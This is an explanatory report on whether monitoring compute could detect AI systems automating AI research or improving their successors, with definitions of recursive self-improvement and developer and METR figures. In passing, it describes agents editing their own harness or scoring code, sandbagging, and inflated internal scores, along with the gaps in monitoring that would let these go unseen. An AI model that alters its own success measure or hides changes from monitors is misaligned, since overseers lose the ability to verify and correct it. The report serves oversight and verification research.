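# Detecting AI Systems That Design Their Successors Through Compute Monitoring

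## Background on AI-built AI and why compute can be monitored

Companies that build large AI models now use those models to help build the next ones. The models write training code, launch experiments and read the results, work that human researchers and engineers did until recently. Compute monitoring is the attempt to learn about such activity from the computing power, or "compute", that it uses. Analysts measure compute in chips, chip-hours or individual arithmetic operations. Governments already monitor some of it, for instance through export controls on advanced chips. It is less clear whether outsiders could use the same methods to detect AI systems designing their own successors.

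In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter warning that automated research could push AI "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems." It asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The letter had over 1,300 signatories, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). No company or country wants to slow down alone, and a joint promise to slow down is hard to trust if nobody can check it. Acceleration from automated research might also be hard to notice. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes a scenario in which it happens secretly inside companies, with few outward signs until the new systems are deployed.

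### From raw data to a working model

A large model is a network of simple processing units, and its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. Training is computation that changes the weights, while inference runs the model with its weights fixed to produce an answer, a piece of code or a score. A law or an agreement might limit one and leave the other unrestricted, so a monitor needs to distinguish between them.

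The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by over 100 independent experts, describes how developers usually build a model. They first collect and clean data, then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, adjusting its weights as it processes them. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. It produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but follows instructions poorly, so developers adapt it through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. According to the same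 survey, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size.

That shift makes compute harder to account for, because reinforcement learning involves both training and inference. *Seer* (2025), a paper on making the process faster, describes a single iteration. The model answers a batch of prompts, which is inference. Evaluators score the answers, software turns the scores into a training signal, and an update changes the weights. The system then sends the new weights to the machines that generate answers, and the next iteration begins. In three production workloads, generating the answers took 63 to 87 per cent of each iteration's time. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports lower shares for Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open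 model. Generation took 49 per cent of the time when the answers were as long as those in ordinary cloud traffic, and 58 per cent when the experimenters lengthened them to imitate extended reasoning. The share therefore depends a good deal on how much text the model writes, which is a lot for reasoning models.

Answers are usually generated outside the training software. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls this "one loop, two engines". An inference engine, vLLM in the guide's case, writes the answers, while a training framework keeps the weights and updates them. Companies use the same sort of engine to serve customers, so an observer who measured only the generating machines would find something close to an ordinary chatbot service. One difference is that these machines receive new weights after every update, whereas a model that serves the public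 normally keeps the same weights from hour to hour.

Final training runs for released models account for a minority of developers' research compute spending. Before committing to a large run, developers test ideas in many small ones, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the compute spending that two Chinese companies disclosed when they listed their shares in Hong Kong with the estimated cost of training their published models. Final training runs made up 22.6 per cent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. For OpenAI in 2024, the estimate is 9.6 per cent of about $5 billion. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation performed than of the spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.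 The sample is also small, with only three companies. But if the pattern holds, a rule that covers only the final run misses most of a developer's research spending, including the small experiments that AI agents can most easily take over.

The remaining uses of compute, evaluation and serving, are both inference. A model answers test questions during evaluation, so that developers can compare it with earlier versions, and answers customers during serving. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between research and serving its products.

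### What a research agent does

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a file system and a command line, with software that lets it plan, act and observe the results. Toner and colleagues divide the human work that a research agent might take on into scientists' tasks (forming hypotheses, designing experiments, interpreting odd results) and engineers' tasks (writing code, keeping runs from crashing, fixing bugs). An agent does some of both in a single working cycle.

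Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, ran such cycles for 1,197 trials, with no human choosing among proposals or repairing failures. In each trial, an agent read the record of earlier trials, proposed a change, rewrote the training code and submitted the run. An evaluator outside the agent's control then added the score, timing and any crash report to the record for the next agent. On one task, pre-training a small language model within a fixed time, an agent found that the code used a slow routine for attention, a core operation in language models, and replaced it. Later agents used the time saved to train on more text. The model's benchmark score rose from 0.1618 to 0.2244 over the whole search. Across all three tasks, the system kept only 45 changes. Another 592 valid runs brought no improvement,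 and the rest crashed, ran over budget or broke some other limit.

In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each of four copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a server with eight GPUs and asked them to turn a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, into a general assistant. After 104 hours, the agents' model averaged 67.3 on six development tests, against 66.5 for the version produced by the vendor's own staff. The work took 500 jobs and 255 full evaluations, and cost about $12,000, including the agents' inference.

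| Step in the cycle | Computing job | Kind of computation |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a change | The agent's model reads past results and reasons about them | Inference |
| Write code, prepare data | The agent's model writes programs; ordinary processors filter and format the data | Inference, plus work that needs no accelerator |
| Launch an experiment | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or merging the weights of saved models | Training, with much inference inside reinforcement learning; merging is brief arithmetic on weights |
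| Read the result | The new model answers test questions, and the agent's model studies the scores | Inference |

These jobs can run in different buildings. Claude's weights are not public, so in the Athanor campaign the agents' reasoning ran on different machines from the training. A monitor at the GPU servers would have recorded fine-tuning jobs and test runs, while one on Claude's side would have recorded a customer making heavy use of a coding assistant. The small model that the campaign produced took no part in further research, so this was not recursive self-improvement, in which the system built in one round builds the next.

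### Why compute became a target for policy

Later writers usually trace the case for governing AI through its hardware to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which credits Tim Hwang with drawing attention to the subject in 2018. The paper starts from the premise that AI development needs data, algorithms and compute, and that the first two are information. Anyone can easily copy a dataset or algorithm once it has been published, or a finished model once its weights have leaked. Chips, however, are physical objects, so an inspector can count them, a seller can refuse to deliver them, and only one user can occupy a chip at a time.

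Chips in large numbers are also hard to hide and expensive to house. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the building around a large cluster can cost several billion dollars. Very few firms can supply the hardware. When the paper came out, Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU design, and the most advanced chip factories depended on lithography machines that only ASML builds. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the same reasons and adds that a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes approximately 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. Monitoring compute is useful because models have become more capable fairly steadily as developers trained them with more of it, and the compute behind notable models had been doubling about every six months.

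Compute also comes in convenient units. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication (FLOP, for floating-point operations, is the usual abbreviation), and the total number of operations is the standard measure of a training run's size. Take an accelerator with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, which is about the rating of an H100. No chip sustains its peak, because it spends part of its time waiting for data and for other chips. If this one averages 40 per cent of peak over the 86,400 seconds of a day, it performs

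10^15 × 0.40 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 operations.

A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. Such a run would keep 100,000 of these chips busy for about 29 days. The Athanor campaign had 32 GPUs for 104 hours. At the same rate, they would have performed about 5 × 10^21 operations, or roughly 1/20,000 of the threshold. The 40 per cent utilisation used here is an assumption. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training and less for reinforcement learning, so the same number of chip-hours can produce quite different numbers of operations.

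Sastry and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in compute monitoring. An owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Spreading a training run over many sites would also make it harder to spot, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says methods for doing this have already made developers less dependent on large central facilities. To protect privacy, Sastry and colleagues also advise leaving small-scale compute out of any regime. That is sensible for most purposes, but it could exempt research agents, whose experiments can fit into four servers. At a leading developer, the same experiments would run inside very large clusters, where the chips are fairly easy to find but it is hard to know what they are doing.

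### Amount, type and purpose

A monitor can ask how much compute an organisation has, what type of job the compute is running, and what the job is for.

Outsiders can already estimate roughly how much compute an AI developer uses without access to its machines. Using power disclosures, financial filings and its own analysis of data centres, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The interval for Google DeepMind is wider, from about 1.0 to 2.5 million, because it is unclear how many of Google's chips go to the laboratory. Errors of that size would be a serious problem for enforcing a precise cap, but they are small enough to identify the large developers.

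Identifying the type of job requires signals from in or near the machines, such as power draw and network traffic. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues expected training and inference to be distinguishable because a cluster that serves customers needs constant internet traffic, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site. But a reinforcement-learning run now spends half its time or more generating text that no customer receives, and a thousand research agents working inside a company would produce inference traffic that could stay on site. Training and inference still differ as computations, but inference no longer implies that a cluster is serving customers.

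The purpose of a computation is hard to determine by monitoring compute. As Sastry and colleagues point out, a chip receives only a stream of very low-level instructions, which don't record who wrote the program or why. The Athanor agents worked with a public training library and starter code that any competent graduate student could have run. If a student had launched one of their fine-tuning jobs with the same data and settings, the power draw, running time and number of operations would have been the same. A monitor might correctly identify the fine-tuning of a model with four billion weights without being able to determine whether a person or an agent chose the experiment, or whether the resulting model will later design anything.

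The developer's files contain evidence on those points. Athanor stores every request and result along with the agents' transcripts, and the logs that Ning and colleagues kept contain the hypothesis and code change behind each trial. An outsider gets these records only if the developer hands them over. Monitoring the hardware alone could at most reveal a pattern of short runs, each followed by a measurement, day and night. Ten of the agents that Ning and colleagues tested completed about 18 trials an hour between them, which is faster than a small human team would manage by hand. But engineers have long used automatic search programs to tune a model's settings, and those programs produce much the same pattern.

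## How routine optimisation differs from recursive self-improvement

People use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to mean several different things, and whether a night of short automated runs is ordinary tuning or part of a self-improving loop depends partly on which meaning is used. The definition has begun to matter for legislation. In *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, was planning a bill to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. Such a ban would have to distinguish the forbidden activity from the automated tuning that AI companies have done for years.

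### Competing definitions

The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, quoted in Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he concluded that this machine could design better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument assumes such a machine, whereas current systems do a good deal of AI research but remain weak in other areas. The argument also includes no reason to expect each new design to bring as large an improvement as the one before.

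More recent definitions start with less demanding cases. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research work to AI systems. It reserves "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for full automation, which needs no human intervention. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, distinguishes "easy" RSI, in which AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI, from "hard" RSI, in which a system rebuilds itself and keeps its memories and goals while becoming more efficient. Easy RSI would rely on ordinary training runs, which use a lot of compute, whereas a system that could rewrite itself without retraining might use very little.

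In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish two kinds of self-improvement by the role of the evaluator, which is whatever gives a candidate a quality score, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a human rater. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended recursive self-improvement changes both the system and the criteria or machinery by which it improves. The survey separately considers who validates each change. People may review every change, changes may be accepted on an automatic score while people audit the results and control deployment, or the loop may run with no human review. Nearly all the work surveyed is bounded, with people still auditing. Under the survey's definition, a loop that runs unattended for weeks is still bounded if it cannot alter its own scoring.

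OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines its self-improvement levels by a model's effect on research. A model reaches "High" if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024. At High, OpenAI will not deploy a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development.

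OpenAI's threshold of one fifth is more specific than what most companies offer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks, and none reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. But OpenAI still has to decide what counts as a generation, and the essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company certifies the threshold itself. The system card for its GPT-5.5 model listed outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but none for self-improvement. The essay suggests a more concrete red line, based on the roughly two months that a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that a leading conference accepts.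 The levels may change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework.

The research group Epoch AI grades individual tasks by how much of the work AI does, on a scale that includes "AI collaborates" and a higher level at which AI "leads". In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote the definition of the higher level as AI "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a human supervises, corrects the course and approves the outputs. They point out that a person can do this without understanding the work. The scale measures delegation, so a company could score highly without any of its models building a better successor.

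The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give developers of models designated by the Secretary of Commerce seven days to report evidence that a model, "when unprompted", had demonstrated an ability to materially accelerate or automate AI research. The duty would apply only if the developer knew or reasonably believed that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. Because the test is ability, a company might have to report a model that had never built anything. However, research agents normally work on instructions, and "when unprompted", read literally, could exclude an agent that automated a month of research because an engineer asked it to. The bill is at an early stage, and LegiScan's tracking page, *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), shows only its referral to a House committee in June.

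A rival bill, described by the Office of Rep. George Whitesides in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, would let federal evaluators ask developers for their own figures on how much development work AI does, including estimates of work completed without human review.

Four questions recur in these definitions and can serve as tests: who chooses the goal and the next step, what the loop changes, whether the new model takes over the next round of research, and whether the gains per round grow, stay the same or shrink. The choice of these questions and the account below of what a compute monitor could observe for each are this report's own analysis, except where a source is named.

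### Who chooses the goal and the next step

In routine optimisation, people choose the goal, such as a shorter running time or a higher test score, and decide what to do with the result. Software may still choose every trial. The agents that Ning and colleagues ran, for example, could choose their steps but not their goals. Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), a Chinese commentary, puts one of its regulatory boundaries near this point. It would allow automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal if the system runs in isolation and keeps logs. Systems that form their own hypotheses and alter their own structure would face limits on resources and compulsory outside tests. At the next level, systems that do most of the research would need a special licence and continuous audits. At the highest level, full RSI, unsupervised development would in principle be forbidden.

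Inference between experiments is one clue that a language model is helping to choose them. A conventional search program chooses its next trial with a little arithmetic on an ordinary processor, while a language-model agent needs inference to read the last result and plan the next experiment. A compute monitor that covers both the experiment cluster and the servers running the agent might record a burst of inference before each new job. However, the same burst would appear if an engineer had chosen the experiment and the agent had only written the code.

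Evidence about the goal has to come from the developer's files and staff. Access permissions are worth checking because they are short and concrete. If the agent's account can edit the scoring code, the loop could change its own definition of success.

### What the loop changes

A loop can change a model's settings, code, training data, weights or design, and some of these changes are easier to detect than others. Faster code completes the same arithmetic in less time, so a monitor that knew the job had stayed the same could measure the improvement. A new design, with more layers or a different form of attention, may change the timing of computation and the amount of memory used. Replacing the training data may have no measurable effect, although generating new data with a model requires inference beforehand. Hardware signals can sometimes be used to distinguish weight updates from inference.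 None of these signals would show whether the changed model was better.

An AI agent can also change without any training. Chen and colleagues use "harness" for everything that surrounds a model and makes it an agent: its instructions, tools, memory and the code that coordinates them. An agent can edit its own harness, because the harness is ordinary text and software. They cite controlled studies in which success at discovery depended heavily on the harness, independently of the model's capability. A research agent could therefore become noticeably better overnight while its weights stayed the same and the cluster ran no training job. A reviewer could find the change by comparing two versions of the files, but someone monitoring power draw would have very little evidence of it.

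### Whether the new model does the next round of research

Recursive self-improvement requires a succession of systems and a process that gets better at producing them. The Athanor campaign stopped after one generation, so it did not meet the first condition. Chen and colleagues write that improvement in automated research "compounds across systems, not within one", so an observer has to follow the chain from each system to the next. They also cite work on "scientific amnesia", in which repeated rounds of post-training made each model better at its tasks than the last, but no knowledge of method accumulated and the process did not become better at producing models.

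A monitor with access to a company's internal network might detect when a new model is put to work on AI research, because the company has to copy the model's weights from the training cluster to the machines that run research agents. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, that means transferring about a terabyte. But companies also copy new models to evaluate them or serve them to customers, and reinforcement learning involves sending out new weights after every update. A transfer would therefore be a reason to ask questions, but only weak evidence of recursive self-improvement.

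The check is much easier if the developer cooperates. Software can compute a hash, or short fingerprint, of the file that a training run produced and compare it with the hash of the file that the research agents load. A match shows that the new model is being used for research. An evaluator would then need to give the old and new models the same research tasks to see whether the replacement made any difference. Bodkin and colleagues mention a proposal for a compulsory delay before a new model may do AI research, which a regulator could hardly enforce without records like these.

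### Whether gains grow, hold or shrink

Even a genuine loop may fade out. Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, models AI progress as a set of feedback loops and shows that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each one. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output for each one per cent change in an input. Take a single loop with invented numbers. A 10 per cent better AI raises research output by 5 per cent (an elasticity of 0.5), and a 10 per cent rise in research output makes the next model 8 per cent better (0.8). The product is 0.4, so the original gain of 10 per cent leads to a further 4 per cent, then 1.6 per cent, and so on:

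10 + 4 + 1.6 + 0.64 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 per cent.

If the product of the elasticities were 1.2, the same 10 per cent gain would lead to a gain of 12 per cent, then 14.4 per cent, and progress would keep accelerating while the elasticities stayed that high. If the product were exactly 1, the gains would stay the same size. Wu roughly calculates from existing data that the loops are currently too weak to sustain an acceleration by themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger. Whether gains can compound while the stock of chips stays fixed is a separate dispute.

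Compute records could supply part of this calculation by showing how many chip-hours each round used and how long passed between large training runs. Shorter rounds on the same number of chips could be a sign that AI is speeding up the work. But a company can also shorten its rounds by buying chips or hiring engineers, and OpenAI's one-fifth measure, which counts calendar time, does not separate those causes from the work of AI. Measuring the size of the gain requires capability tests, preferably ones that the loop has not been optimising for. Wu distinguishes narrow improvement on AI research benchmarks from broader improvement at economically valuable tasks, and a loop could improve steadily on the benchmarks while barely improving at the broader tasks.

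### Four hard cases

The table gives a judgement on each case, again as original analysis.

| Case | Who chooses | What changes | Does the new model do the next round? | Gains per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated hyperparameter search | People set the goal and range; a program picks trials | Settings | No | Shrink |
| AlphaEvolve speeding up Gemini's training code | People set the goal; Gemini proposes code | Code | It can, if engineers plug in a newer Gemini | Small, with a ceiling |
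| A model writing its successor's training data | Mostly people | Data, then weights | Only the data-writing | Depend on how well something checks the data |
| An agent team with human approval at each stage | Agents propose; a person approves | Potentially everything | Depends on the developer | Unknown without capability tests |

Hyperparameters are settings that developers fix before a run begins, such as the size of each weight update. A search program tries combinations of them, often using earlier scores to choose the next, and the improvements shrink as it approaches the best values in the range. This search is routine, though its many short runs can resemble those of a research agent.

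AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, is harder to classify. Gemini, the company's language model, writes candidate programs, automatic evaluators score them, and an evolutionary search builds on the best. Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made a kernel (a small, heavily used piece of code) 23 per cent faster. The kernel multiplies large matrices during Gemini's own training, and the speedup cut total training time by 1 per cent. People sometimes misquote the 23 per cent as the saving in training time.

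A kernel that runs 23 per cent faster needs about 19 per cent less time for the same work. If that cut total training time by 1 per cent, the kernel must have accounted for about 5 per cent of the total, and even an infinitely fast replacement could save no more than that. So a model did help to train its own successors, and a later Gemini could propose the next improvement, but further improvements to this kernel would soon save very little. An outside monitor would probably miss a saving of 1 per cent, because Epoch AI's estimates of how many chips a developer uses are uncertain by tens of per cent.

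Chen and colleagues say this sort of feedback into infrastructure has become routine engineering. They are more interested in systems such as POISE, which searches for new algorithms for training language models, because a better training method could make each later model more capable, while a faster kernel mainly makes it cheaper. The difference is in the code, since both kinds of system produce the same sequence of a proposal, a test run and a score.

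When a model writes training data for its successor, it typically attempts many problems, a checker keeps the correct solutions, and the next model trains on them. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) argues that a crude form of recursive improvement is already under way here, because agents can speed up every part of reinforcement learning, including interviews with the human experts whose work the practice tasks imitate. The argument has some merit, since the successor will probably write the next batch of data. But people usually still decide what the data should teach, and the process depends on the checker. According to Chen and colleagues, self-training works where software can check answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where it cannot.

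In compute records, an AI system designing its successor would appear as a long stretch of inference that served no customers, followed by a training run. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small, cheap model on a large model's answers, looks the same, but the resulting model is usually weaker than the large one.

The definitions differ most on the agent team. A-Evolve-Training, a system discussed by Chen and colleagues, shows what such a team can do without approvals. Over several weeks and four rounds, it ran the whole post-training process for a model with 30 billion weights, proposing changes to data and methods, launching runs, reading the evaluations and deciding what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry had 0.87, and placed eighth of about 4,000. People had set the objective and the range of options. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday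 fear hidden in self-improving AI*, reports an OpenAI employee's account of AI systems similarly running the experiments for new experimental models under human direction.

If a person must approve each stage, the process is no longer RSI under AISI's definition, because it needs human intervention. It fits Epoch AI's "leads" level quite well. It could also meet OpenAI's measure of speed, which doesn't take human approval into account, if it produced new generations fast enough.

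Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. They propose that independent auditors select a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If those people fail, work on that piece would stop until the team has fixed the problem. Rejection rates and time spent on review would also be informative. Compute records mostly would not, because idle accelerators are expensive and a scheduler would run other jobs while the team waited for approval.

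### The objection about the "self"

Salvaggio, writing in November 2026, asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. He borrows a premise from Chen and colleagues that every improvement loop relies on a signal that stands in for human judgement. Such signals exist for particular tasks, especially those with checkable answers, such as coding. Coding is one component of AI research, and Salvaggio sees no reason to expect a model that gets better at it to improve at the others. He adds that the agents in a team are usually copies of one trained model, so their choices converge, which he compares to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

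His main evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers that human scientists had submitted to a major conference, and those scientists graded the agents' attempts. The agents could build the experimental setups, but they failed badly at choosing hypotheses, responding to feedback and abandoning an approach that had clearly stopped working.

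Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is best understood as a recursive process that does not require the same system to persist throughout. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) defines it as one AI system designing and creating a better one, which creates a better one in turn. The machine Good described in 1965 also designed other machines. A company's collection of models, tools and evaluators could likewise improve from year to year even if engineers replaced every part of it.

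A-Evolve-Training offers some evidence against the remaining worry, which is about signals. Partway through its run, the system's internal test scores reached record highs while its results on the external target did not move. The system identified the mismatch and began to count high internal scores against candidates. So at least one automated loop has detected that its own measure of success had become unreliable. However, people had chosen its goal, whereas the experiment that Salvaggio describes tested the choice of what to investigate. Stronger models may make that choice better than the ones available last summer. For now, the reply answers the objection about identity but only slightly weakens the one about research judgement.

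Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is harder to monitor if the definition doesn't require a system to improve itself. If RSI had to happen inside a single system, an inspector could watch that system. If it can happen across a chain of different models, possibly in different buildings, the inspector needs records of which model contributed to which successor.

### The gap in verification

Governments that want to limit self-improvement would need developers to show that a training loop is not improving itself past a threshold. Chen and colleagues looked for methods that could demonstrate this and found none yet in the technical literature. They call this the most neglected research area their survey identified. Theory, limits and safety together account for only 60 of its 1,250 papers. Their searches targeted research on self-improvement up to early July 2026, so they could have missed relevant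 work in hardware security or cryptography. They also acknowledge that they can observe the leading companies only through what those companies publish.

Part of the difficulty is choosing a threshold. Bodkin and colleagues cite interviews with 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Several doubted that anyone could draw a useful red line. One said that the more concrete a line becomes, the less closely it matches the intelligence explosion people worry about. Automated training runs would be easy to count, for instance, but a limit of 1,000 a month would catch hyperparameter searches and miss a single run that an AI system had designed from start to finish.

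Proving that no recursive self-improvement is taking place also requires monitoring all of a developer's compute. A developer could show that every job on one cluster was routine while agents elsewhere edited their own harness or prepared data for the next model. Chen and colleagues point to inference that a company runs internally and feeds back into training, which is harder for outsiders to observe than inference for customers. Thresholds based on training compute may not count this internal inference at all.

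## What developers report about AI doing their research

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their own research AI now does. The figures come from material that no outside compute monitor has, such as agents' transcripts, records of which tasks succeeded, and internal job schedules. They are therefore better evidence than any external signal of who chooses the next step in research. But the companies chose the measures themselves, and Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence before publication.

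### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" is a level on Epoch AI's scale at which a person still supervises. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the share of work at the "collaborates" level or higher was above 90 per cent.

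Anthropic's own models did the rating. If they tend to overrate Claude's contribution, the estimate is too high, although a constant bias would distort the level more than the trend. The estimate also measures work rather than compute. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks and account for a small fraction of the chip-hours or most of them, depending on which tasks it led.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates that when researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 per cent of them unaided, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely by kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75 per cent of the time on complex code for inference systems.

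An earlier post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company measured success up to July. An AI classifier read the sessions, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, which probably removed many of the vaguer research tasks. The success rate could also change without any change in the agents, because researchers decide what to delegate. It would rise if they handed over more of the tasks that agents do well and fall if they handed over harder ones.

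The September post has some evidence on who is in charge. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by research phase, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and grew further by August. Technical help and the monitoring of runs also increased a lot, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output. That partly supports OpenAI's statement that people still set its priorities, but a decision takes few words, so an agent could choose a month's experiments in one paragraph and then write 100,000 lines of code to carry them out.

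The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic experiment that tested the choice of next step more directly, comparing Claude's choice with the human researcher's at difficult moments taken from real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Fist and colleagues cite a separate project on an open problem in AI safety, in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, against 23 per cent for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. Both results measure ability and don't show how often Anthropic lets Claude decide the next step.

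A large gain in engineering speed may speed up research as a whole much less. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up AI progress by a factor of only about 1.15 to 1.2. The effect is smaller because engineering is only one part of research labour, and better algorithms also require compute for experiments. Algorithmic progress is perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of all progress, and the rest comes from bigger training runs and more spending on data. If the share is 70 per cent, the post's estimate implies that algorithms are improving only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as they would without the faster engineering. These are one outsider's guesses, but they show why the amount of AI-written code at a company is a poor measure of how fast its research is moving. OpenAI itself says that such counts are easy to collect and hard to interpret.

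### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside look at a working laboratory so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

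METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The finding covers only well-specified tasks (those with clear answers), and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The opening of the Associated Press report in Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), left out the limit to well-specified tasks and said that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

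The main measurement behind the estimate is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Models were also nearing the top scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure.

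METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but was substantially uncertain about the share and thought that other factors had influenced the acceleration in late 2025. If the contributions simply add, a doubling of the old pace would mean that AI had added 80 per cent to it and other causes 20 per cent. At the low end of METR's range, the same share would mean that AI had added only about 24 per cent. AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". This was not yet recursive self-improvement under the UK AI Security Institute's definition, which requires full automation.

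METR was more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. If METR is right, an outsider who tracked Anthropic's training compute throughout the year, even with perfect accuracy, would have seen nothing unusual while progress on these tasks roughly doubled. The compute used for agents' inference may have grown much faster than training compute, but the outsider would have had to count it separately.

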